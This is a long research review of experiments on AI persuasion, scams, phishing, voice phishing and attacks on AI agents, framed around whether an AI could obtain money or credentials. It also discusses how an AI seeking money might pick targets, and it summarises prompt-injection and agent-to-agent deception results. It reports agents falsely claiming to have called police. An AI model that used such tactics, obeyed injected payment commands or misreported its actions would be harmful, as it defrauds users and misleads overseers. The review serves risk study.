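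In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had discussed something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. Both figures measure whether people signed, rather than how strongly they agreed.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second had eight persuasion strategies. The correlation between the two effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few groups, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their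 opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could choose freely among all the strategies.

Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Claim density, which explains the opinion results well, may therefore do little to help an AI get money or access. An AI that wanted either might do better to look for people already inclined to agree and give them a reason to act now.

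#### Choosing a product and paying for it

Shopping experiments test persuasion in a setting closer to spending money. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose one to receive after the experiment. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the participants who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote those books.

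Showing sponsored books first in a chat made little difference, so the chatbot's advice must have caused most of the effect. The chatbot praised the sponsored books, but the techniques most closely associated with success were warning about the other books and describing them dully. It rarely made things up. Only 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias. When the researchers warned people beforehand and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, a decrease too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered the share who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%, but also made people less likely to notice the bias.

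Participants could then trade their book for $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between people the chatbot had persuaded and people who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues infer from this that people really wanted the books the chatbot had recommended. That seems right, but it also means that the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them more willing to give up a dollar for it. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash.

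An AI trying to get money may find it hard to persuade Maya, the bakery owner, to spend £500 that she had not planned to spend. But if she is already going to pay £500 for flour, an assistant that recommends suppliers only has to influence which one she pays. The ebook experiment is much better evidence that an AI can redirect planned spending than that it can prompt unplanned spending, although the stakes were low and the participants had no history with any of the sellers.

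### A £1 gift to Save the Children

The fourth experiment comparing AI with skilled humans measured gifts of real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that worked for the charity Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. In those years the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes for doing well.

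The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments. Its instructions were to give people concrete facts about what a donation would achieve, rather than general facts about the issue, which had worked poorly for petitions.

The software randomly assigned 1,528 participants to talk to the AI, 1,019 to talk to a canvasser and 341 to talk to an AI about a neutral subject. The typical conversation had five turns and took ten minutes. Afterwards, participants chose how much of their £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

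| Persuader | Extra given per person, compared with the control group | Extra given per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 6.6p | £66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3p | £213 |

The AI was therefore about three times as effective as professionals raising money for a cause their firm knew well. The estimates are quite uncertain, with plausible ranges of 16.6p to 26p for the AI's effect and 1.5p to 11.6p for the canvassers', but the AI's lead of 14.7p is too large to attribute to chance.

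Most of the AI's 14.7p lead came from people giving more than they would have given a canvasser, rather than from additional donors. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and since nobody could give more than £1, the additional donors can account for at most about 6p of the lead. As with the petitions, the AI seems to have been better at getting more from willing people than at persuading those who would otherwise have refused.

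In the earlier petition experiments, an AI had raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions by only 8p a person. The charities, models and instructions all differed, so the gap doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in between. Even small donations evidently depend a lot on the cause and the way of asking.

### Months later, and in ordinary use

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants. Of those in the opinion experiments, 2,782 rated their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect lasted slightly less well, falling from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

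Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation and decided again how much to give. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. They had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a second invitation may differ from those who don't.

Decay of this kind is a serious obstacle to an AI that needs lasting support, such as an employee who will keep its secret for a year. It matters much less when the AI needs only a single payment or login. A donor may regret a gift months later, but the money has already been given, and a password has to work only long enough for an attacker to log in.

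People in all these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Most users never ask a chatbot to change their mind, so it may have far fewer opportunities to persuade them in daily life. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid American voters to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

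For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It could raise the subject only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

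On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert persuasion changed the share of people in favour by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. This is close to the 21.3 points in the donation experiment, but the two figures measure different things. On the researchers' fuller five-point measure, the open conversation moved people by about half a point, equivalent to 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for British policies.

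The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject had over twice as many of these conversations as other users and were no more persuaded, so rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. A few passing sentences may not persuade people much. The effect was about three times the average among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the final 24 hours, and smaller when the researchers counted openings over the final week. Those comparisons are not fully random, but they suggest that much of a brief mention's influence fades within days.

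Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less inclined to keep using it. People in the open conversation were far more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but it still changed their views. Recognising the persuasion therefore gave them limited protection, at least on a subject few people feel strongly about.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the political risk from chatbots. This is persuasive for elections, because a company trying to influence millions of users would have to keep bringing up politics and would probably be caught. It is less clear what this implies for money and access. An AI that wants £500 must eventually ask for it openly, and the open conversations were the effective ones. An assistant that handles invoices and logins also has natural reasons to mention payments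 and passwords every day, whereas basic income seldom comes up.

### Savings and passwords

Giving away 21p is very different from handing over one's savings. Participants in the donation experiment were giving from a bonus they had received a few minutes earlier, and could lose no more than £1. Hackenburg and colleagues list large and recurring donations among the outcomes that still need testing.

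The petition experiments offer a little evidence about larger sums, because the researchers randomly varied the bonus from 50p to £4. The AI raised giving by 4.9% of the bonus overall, and by 12p, or roughly 4% of the bonus, among people who had £2 or £4. The share hardly fell as the amount grew, but £4 is still a small sum. The pattern can't safely be extended to someone with £40,000, especially as almost everyone in the ebook pilot preferred $2 to a book they had just chosen.

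The recipient also made the decision easier. Save the Children is a well-known charity, the persuader gained nothing from the gift, and a university study had arranged for the money to reach the charity. An AI asking for money for itself would have none of these advantages, but it could lie about who was asking, and a person who believed the lie would think they were making the same choice as the participants. The donation experiment is therefore fairly good evidence of how well an AI might collect small sums for a fake charity. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would give large sums to a stranger, whoever the stranger claimed to represent.

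Nobody in these experiments asked for a password. The closest request was to sign a petition, which meant typing a name and email address into a website. But people often give out their email addresses, and many have heard repeated warnings never to share a password. Because a person either reveals a password or keeps it, the share of people who gave anything is a better comparison than the average gift. The AI led the canvassers by 6 percentage points on that measure, much less than its lead in money raised.

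At 21.3p a person, raising £500 would take about 2,350 conversations, or nearly 400 hours at ten minutes each. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, so that much of their time would cost roughly £4,700. To make a profit, an AI would need people who would listen without being paid, or who had far more than £1 to give.

Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and enrolled 4,423, about one in 1,100. Those who took part were probably more open to talking with a chatbot than those who ignored the email, so the results may exaggerate how persuasive AI would be with the general public. This matters less for fraud, because a fraudster also hears back only from people who choose to reply, and their behaviour determines how much the fraudster can take.

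## Experiments on scams and stolen credentials

Researchers can't steal from people to test how easily an AI could, so experiments on fraud use harmless requests instead, such as installing a safe app, clicking a link that leads to an explanation, or reading out an invented password. These are closer to real fraud than a request to donate to Save the Children, because whoever makes them lies about who they are or why they are asking. But the target loses nothing, so the results are better evidence of how readily people trust a scammer than of how much they would lose to one.

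### A week of messages from a stranger

Romance-baiting is fraud that builds emotional trust and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three stages. In the Hook stage, scammers message large numbers of strangers and pick out those who seem lonely and have money. In the Line stage, they spend weeks or months becoming a friend or partner to each one. In the Sinker stage, they get the victim to put money into a fraudulent cryptocurrency platform that displays invented profits.

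To test the middle stage, the researchers had 22 people, mostly from a university community, chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. Participants agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner and believed that both were people. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a program built mainly on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners had an invented life story and a plan for the week drawn from scammers' playbooks, but they kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. The program waited before replying, added typing errors, split long messages into short ones, and started a new conversation after a long silence.

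On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a safe phone app. The human recommended a puzzle app, and the model recommended a productivity app. The model's request succeeded with 46% of participants and the human's with 18%.

In a group of 22, that means about ten people installed the model's app and four installed the human's. Taken separately, the plausible ranges are roughly 27% to 65% for the model and 7% to 39% for the humans. Because the same people met both partners, a better comparison counts those who installed only one of the two apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four had refused the model, the figure would be 7%. The two apps also differed, and some people may have had more use for a productivity app than for puzzles. The trial is decent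 evidence that the model was no worse than the humans at getting compliance, but weak evidence that it was two and a half times as good.

The evidence about trust is stronger. Participants rated the model higher on an average of three standard questionnaires, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. They also sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called its company "almost addictive", and another praised it as a good listener. A program can reply attentively all day without tiring, which is hard for a person with other work to do.

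The human partners were beginners who did the chatting as part of their ordinary jobs. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues accept that these beginners probably performed worse than a criminal syndicate's workers would.

Some participants suspected the program. One asked whether it was using AI to write its answers, but believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues think this was mostly hindsight. People might also have noticed oddities but liked their partner too much to ask about them, which would make suspicion a less reliable defence.

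Installing an app is a sensible stand-in for the start of the Sinker stage, when victims often install a fake investment platform. But it is much easier to agree to install a free app than to transfer savings. The participants had also promised to keep talking for a week, while many targets of a real scam would have stopped replying on the first day.

### What scam workers say about AI

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking victims whom the syndicates had forced to work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

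The researchers used the interviews to map one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, which consist of scripted text conversations. The other 13% managed the operation, took and laundered the victims' money, and ran the technology. These shares come from a single division and may differ elsewhere.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, to make their English sound like that of a wealthy professional, and to draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to answer several victims at once.

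Nobody described an operation that used AI for the whole Line stage. The main reason was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. The syndicates let only senior staff handle the Sinker stage, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep that job even after AI takes over the earlier conversations.

This counts somewhat against the idea that talking is all an AI would need. The people who know the trade best use AI to build the friendship over time but prefer a human to make the request. Caution or habit could explain that preference, and nobody has tested whether humans are in fact better at it. But even a perfect conversationalist would need a fake platform, accounts to receive the money and a way to launder it. The platform is the easiest of these to get. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy, with its source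 code, cost a little over $200 on an ordinary shopping site.

Filters that read the messages offer little protection against romance-baiting scams. The researchers generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three moderation tools, which identified none of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 did flag 97.6% of a comparable set of tax scams, but those contain threats and demands, while a message asking how somebody's day went contains nothing to flag. A bank that examines the payment has a better chance of catching the scam, because it can notice an unusual transfer without recognising the false friend.

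### Phishing emails

Phishing is sending messages to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient. Researchers usually measure success by the click rate, the share of recipients who open the link.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities by telling them they would receive marketing emails. One group received an ordinary spam email that mentioned a research seminar. Another received an invitation, written by human experts, to join a research project at a well-known university. For the other two groups, an AI system searched the web for each person's work and interests and wrote them an individual email. In one of these two groups, a person could improve the AI's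 emails. The web searches found accurate and useful information for 88% of targets.

The AI emails did about as well as the experts' invitation, with click rates of 54% to 56%. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) give the same rates in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. But each group had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also sent everyone in their group the same email, which was possible because all the recipients were students or researchers. The study therefore compared individually tailored AI emails with one well-chosen human email, and it can't show how well the experts could have done with the same personal information.

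AI did less well in a much larger experiment. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, tested 7,700 people during a university's phishing-awareness training. The researchers' software needed only an email address to search the web for its owner and write a tailored message. The security company Phishing Tackle lists the click rates for all four kinds of email, including one that people wrote by hand for a group of 100.

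In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails, and each received one to three. One email offered free coffee at a charity event. Meta's AI wrote it in response to a request that openly stated the aim of scamming people for money.

| Experiment | Ordinary phishing | Skilled human writers | AI |
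|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | 12% | 54% | 54% alone, 56% with human help |
| University training, 7,700 people | 4.1% | 24.2% (100 people) | 3.7% generic, 10.0% tailored |
| Heiding and Lermen, 108 older people | Not tested | Not tested | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails |

Comparisons within a row are more informative than comparisons between rows, which mostly reflect who received the emails and what they expected. In the university experiment, AI had no advantage at writing generic emails, but looking up the recipients raised its click rate from about 4% to 10%. The hand-written emails still had more than twice that click rate. Only 100 people received them, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance if those people were otherwise similar to the rest.

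Whether that gap matters depends on whether the attacker needs to fool a particular person. Suppose any account at a company with 50 employees would be useful, and each employee independently has a 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Even at the generic AI rate of 3.7%, it is about 85%. The real chances would be lower, because a colleague who spots the email may warn the others. An attacker who needs to fool one particular finance manager would do much better with a skilled human writer.

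The results don't show whether older people are easier or harder to fool than anyone else. The researchers sent no emails to younger people and no human-written emails for comparison, and the emails used less personal information than those in the other experiments, so the low rate doesn't show that older people are safer. In an interview afterwards, an 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked said they had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

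Since 2023, the security company Hoxhunt has compared AI's phishing emails with those of its own red team, specialists who carry out practice attacks. It reported that AI had gone from being 31% less effective than the specialists to 24% more effective by March 2025. AI overtook them because their emails became much less effective. The specialists' success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.25%, while AI's fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.78%, according to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025). Recipients may have learned to recognise the human team's style, or the team may have changed its methods. Either way, the results are poor evidence that AI became better at phishing, although SecurityWeek described them as a 55% improvement in AI's performance.

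None of these experiments involved stealing passwords. Some people who click through to a false login page will leave without entering a password, so click rates are only an upper limit on how many passwords such an attack could collect. The true number could be much lower.

### Telephone calls

A phone call gives the target less time to think than an email, but a human caller can hold only one conversation at a time. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) removed that limit by automating voice phishing, or "vishing". Their system places calls, transcribes speech, generates replies with a GPT-4 model and speaks them aloud.

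The researchers paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company and help anyone who rang. Each received three calls and did not know that the caller was a machine. Two calls were innocent. In the other, the system posed as a colleague or business partner and tried to get one of three pieces of fictional information: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login details or the secretary's social security number.

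Overall, 52% of participants gave the AI the information it asked for. The figure was 77% among those whose only instruction was to be professional, and 33% among those who watched a video explaining that fraudsters had already attacked the company by phone and that staff were responsible for protecting its information. Between these two groups, the share who disclosed login details fell from 14 people in 20 to 6 in 20.

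These rates may be too high, because the participants had no real job or secret to protect. For the group given the strongest warning, the rate may instead be too low, since few receptionists have watched a video about phone fraud minutes before a scam call. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a human scammer. Each successful attack cost only $0.50 to $1.16.

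Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 48 never directly refused. They offered to transfer the caller to a colleague or asked for the request by email, and the system then hung up. A secretary who sends every password request to the IT department can use this defence without judging whether the caller is honest. Longer calls were also less likely to succeed, perhaps because the extra time allowed doubts to develop or because people who already had doubts asked more questions.

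#### The DEF CON contest

DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, runs a contest in which teams phone real companies that don't know about the contest. McKay (2024), in *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks*, explains that callers score points for information about an employer's security, such as which antivirus software it uses, how staff lock up at night and what happens to old keycards. They can also score by getting an employee to visit a harmless imitation of a phishing page. Callers may not ask for passwords, frighten anyone or pretend to be the police.

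In 2024 the organisers, JC and Stephanie Carruthers, both experienced social engineers, competed against an AI system. Each side had 22 minutes. Perry Carpenter, who helped build the system and works for a company that sells security training, reports the scores in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing* (2024). The AI met 17 objectives and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because they went after more valuable information. They averaged 125 points per objective, compared with about 85 for the AI.

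Carpenter says the humans had invented a cover story that let them ask for the most valuable items at the start of the call, while the AI worked up to them. He argues that a better prompt would have closed the gap. That is plausible, but if the prompt had included a cover story, a person would have done part of the AI's job. In any case, a 50-point difference in a single round doesn't show which side was better. Carpenter also says that none of the employees the AI called seemed hesitant, which may be the more important result.

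DEF CON later held a contest for AI callers only. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice*, written by the winning team, describes how the team's system, which used GPT-4o, persuaded someone to visit a phishing address and read back an error code from the page. A real attacker could have put a fake login form there. The team doesn't give a success rate, so the example shows that such calls can work but not how often they do.

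Neither experiment tested whether real employees would give up real passwords. Nobody asked the DEF CON employees for theirs, and the passwords in the secretary experiment were made up. AI callers can probably get ordinary staff to describe their company's defences, which would help an attacker plan a break-in. It is much less certain how often the same staff would give such a caller a working login. Even a working password might not be enough if the company also requires a physical key.

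### When the target is another model

Testing an AI con artist on another AI is quicker than recruiting people, and nobody gets hurt. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, an early test of this kind, one model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment from another model. Money Talks, an early Google DeepMind test with a similar aim, measured whether a chatbot could persuade human volunteers to give up money they had just received.

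Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, ran 18,648 conversations between a model playing a scammer and a model playing an ordinary user, in English and Chinese. The scammer succeeded in about 5% of them, and the simulated user recognised the fraud in roughly a third. Many of the others reached the ten-turn limit without a result, and some ended because a model refused to continue. The researchers had already excluded OpenAI's GPT models, which would not play a scammer.

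Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the 5% as an estimate of how often real scams work. A model playing a victim has no savings and can't be lonely, tired or in love. Its training data also included a great deal about fraud, which may make it harder to fool than a person. But it has no relatives who might notice a strange payment, so the experiment could also overstate how often scams succeed. The conversations had ten turns, while a romance-baiting scam can last for months.

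The score also depends as much on the victim as on the scammer. A scammer that gets money from a gullible model every time may get nothing from a cautious one, and nobody knows which of the two responds more like a person. Developers can still use such tests to compare successive models against the same target, but a doubling of the success rate would not necessarily mean that twice as many people would pay.

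### Agents that hold the accounts

Some people now let AI agents pay bills and manage accounts for them. If Maya did this for her bakery, a fraudster might try to deceive her agent instead of her. Experiments that test scams on a model would then involve the kind of target the fraudster faces, rather than a stand-in for a person.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that controlled a user's accounts in simulated apps for payments, shopping, work, travel and other daily activities. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who messaged the agent while posing as someone the user trusted. The attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked sensitive information. The researchers wrote the benchmark's 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, using real fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists.

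All 11 models fell for some attacks. The table shows the Chinese-language results for six of the models. In the right-hand column, the attacker also used prompt injection, which here means adding direct commands to the messages, such as an order to ignore safety rules and send the money.

| Agent | Deceived by ordinary messages | Deceived when the attacker added commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
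| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted attacks better when the attacker added commands, probably because the commands made the fraud obvious. Adding commands made attacks on GPT-5.4 nearly four times as successful. Ordinary attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 43.1% of the time in English, more than twice the rate in Chinese. An agent that resists one kind of attack may therefore be quite vulnerable to another.

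Many successful attacks began with a small request. The attacker might ask for a ¥50 registration fee and then work up to ¥3,000 or more, and the agent would judge each payment without considering the total. The largest loss in a single conversation was over ¥40,000. In other attacks, the agent followed a link to a phishing page, took the user's real password from the password manager and typed it into the login form, where a person might have hesitated.

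The agents could often have exposed the lie by contacting the relative or colleague the attacker was impersonating. Even the most careful model checked fewer than a third of the claims it could have. Attacks succeeded much more often in tasks where the agent could not reach anyone to ask, although the attackers in those tasks also knew more about the user. In the hardest tasks, an accomplice answered the agent's question and confirmed the false story.

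Some agents falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 unfounded claims about its actions across the Chinese tasks, compared with 54 for GPT-6. This makes an agent's account of an attack unreliable, and a user who believed it might not contact the bank in time.

Telling agents to be careful helped them resist attacks but also made them refuse more legitimate requests. With an added safety instruction, GPT-5.4 gave in to only 0.6% of ordinary attacks in Chinese. In a separate test, it refused 55% of legitimate requests with the instruction, up from 45% without it. Few people would keep an assistant that refused half of their family's genuine requests, so its low rate of losses partly reflects caution that most users would switch off.

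He and colleagues also compared attack plans written by people and by AI. Against Qwen3-8B, the human plans succeeded 84.3% of the time and the best set of AI plans 31.3%. The AI plans asked for too much too soon and mentioned details that didn't match the user's life. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human planners spent about an hour on each task, while the AI planners received little more than a topic and a difficulty level. But a model carried out the human plans very effectively, which suggests these systems were better at running a scam than planning one. The human team's winning cover story at DEF CON is consistent with this.

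An attacker could find it easier to deceive many AI agents than many people, because thousands of users may rely on the same model and a trick that works on one assistant will probably work on others. However, the developer can also correct the weakness in all of them at once, whereas the public's judgement can't be improved that quickly.

The attacker could be an AI agent too. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had one agent ask another to do something the second agent's user had not approved. When the request included a reminder that the second agent had already agreed to help with a related task, the share of unauthorised actions that agent attempted rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The experiment used a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two invented tasks, and larger models may be harder to mislead. Boots counted attempts separately from completed actions because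 a permission check outside the model can still stop them. Similarly, a daily limit that Maya had set with her bank would cap her losses even if someone completely deceived her assistant.

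## Frauds and losses involving deployed chatbots

Outside these experiments, people lose their savings to fraud every day, and chatbots now play some part in it. The relevance of a loss to the argument depends on who deceived the victim. Usually a criminal used AI as a tool. Sometimes a chatbot misled its own user without anyone intending fraud. An AI system could also pursue money for itself. Some people think Truth Terminal, an AI persona that attracted money on social media, did this. Official statistics don't separate these cases, but human criminals are responsible for almost everything they record.

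### Counting fraud that involves AI

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where Americans report online crime, began labelling complaints that involved AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. They made up about 2% of the million complaints the center received that year and 4% of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
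|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (tricking firms into misdirecting payments) | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar frauds | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

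A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That could include a complaint from someone who invested in a fake AI company or in a "trading robot" that never existed. The total includes the full loss from each such complaint, however small a part AI played.

The label can also miss many cases that involved AI, because it depends on what victims noticed. A victim who later learns that a celebrity's endorsement was a fabricated video knows that AI was involved, but one who spent three months exchanging affectionate messages usually can't tell whether a model wrote them. This may be why the AI-related share is much lower for romance fraud than for investment fraud, even though all 34 scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT in their daily work.

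The FBI says total investment losses are far larger than the losses linked to AI, and that this shows many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. They probably don't, but the gap isn't evidence of it, because it would be the same if criminals had carried out the other $8 billion of fraud without AI.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Roughly two-thirds of that gap arises because investment fraud, where losses are largest, is much more common among the AI-related complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss is $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. For all other crimes, the averages are $14,500 and $13,100. The rest of the gap could mean that AI helps fraudsters a little, or that people who lose more write fuller complaints and are more likely to mention AI.

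British figures are far smaller. The City of London Police (2026), the lead force for fraud, counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims named AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Victims of investment fraud alone lost that much every four days on average in 2025, according to Report Fraud's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025*.

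The American AI total is roughly 70 times the British one, but the American population is only five to six times as large. Scam gangs work across borders, so they are unlikely to use AI so much more against Americans. Most of the difference probably comes from how the two bodies count. The fivefold rise in British reports is also hard to interpret, because over the same period the public was learning about fabricated videos and cloned voices, and a new reporting service replaced the old one.

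All these totals leave out people who never come forward. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares its $150 billion estimate with the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI. If that estimate is right, only about a seventh of the losses are reported.

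### Payments that victims made themselves

Ordinary fraud is also relevant to whether talk alone can get people to hand over money. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body, puts payments that customers were deceived into making themselves at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19%, in about 248,000 cases. In the United States, 12,444 people aged 60 or over reported losing more than $100,000 each to online crime, mostly fraud. The donation experiments could measure only gifts of a few pounds, but the fraud figures show that persuasion sometimes obtains a person's savings too. They don't show how many people refused.

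The British figures also show declines in some kinds of fraud. In invoice fraud, the victim means to pay a real supplier or solicitor, but the criminal substitutes another account. Losses from it fell to their lowest since 2020, as did losses to people posing as the police or bank staff. Losses from "CEO fraud", in which the criminal poses as a senior executive and orders a payment, fell to £5.6 million. Banks' name checks and payment warnings may explain some of the decline.

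These checks are much less effective when the victim trusts the person they are paying. Investment, romance, advance-fee and purchase scams all reached record highs, and together rose 35% to £437 million. Many begin with small payments that look normal. If an assistant sent Maya, the bakery owner, an invoice with the wrong account details, her bank might well catch it, but if the assistant spent months persuading her to invest in a bakery chain that didn't exist, she would be paying the company she meant to pay. Some of the record losses come from scams that started years earlier, because UK Finance counts a fraud only when a bank confirms it.

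Criminals also persuade people to hand over credentials. According to UK Finance, a common way to misuse a stolen card is to trick its owner into revealing a one-time passcode, which lets the criminal make a purchase or add the card to a digital wallet. Card fraud continues, but the codes have helped reduce the average loss per case, which fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

### What models did for scammers

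Companies that run chatbots have information that police statistics lack, because criminals' requests pass through their systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that the company banned. Its members used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles and investment experts, write and translate messages, and make pictures of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some posed as lovers and later brought up gold or cryptocurrency, while others posed as police officers and demanded fines.

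The network's members also used ChatGPT for office work, including records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts, which fits accounts of forced labour in the region's scam compounds. OpenAI thinks the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Members wrote about victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify this and nobody knows the total.

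People ran this network's scam and used the model to translate, write copy and produce forgeries. This matches OpenAI's findings from the previous October. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it.

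Some people sell chatbot help to scammers. Anthropic (2025) included a romance-scam bot among its case studies of fraud. The bot ran on the messaging app Telegram and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning emotionally intelligent, according to the news article *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. One user uploaded a picture of a man in a tie and asked how best to compliment him. The bot had more than 10,000 customers a month, but nobody has established how many of them took any money from victims.

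The most automated of these operations sought access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state espionage. The group used Claude to build and run a system that registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for recipients who fell for them. Its main trick abused a genuine sign-in process so that victims who completed it gave the attacker access to their email. The group took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. Its human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions, though people still chose the targets. The group also combined phishing with ordinary hacking, such as taking over the systems behind hotel wifi.

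Other attackers in the same report had little need to persuade anyone. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. An AI trying to get credentials might also find this easier than persuading people to share them.

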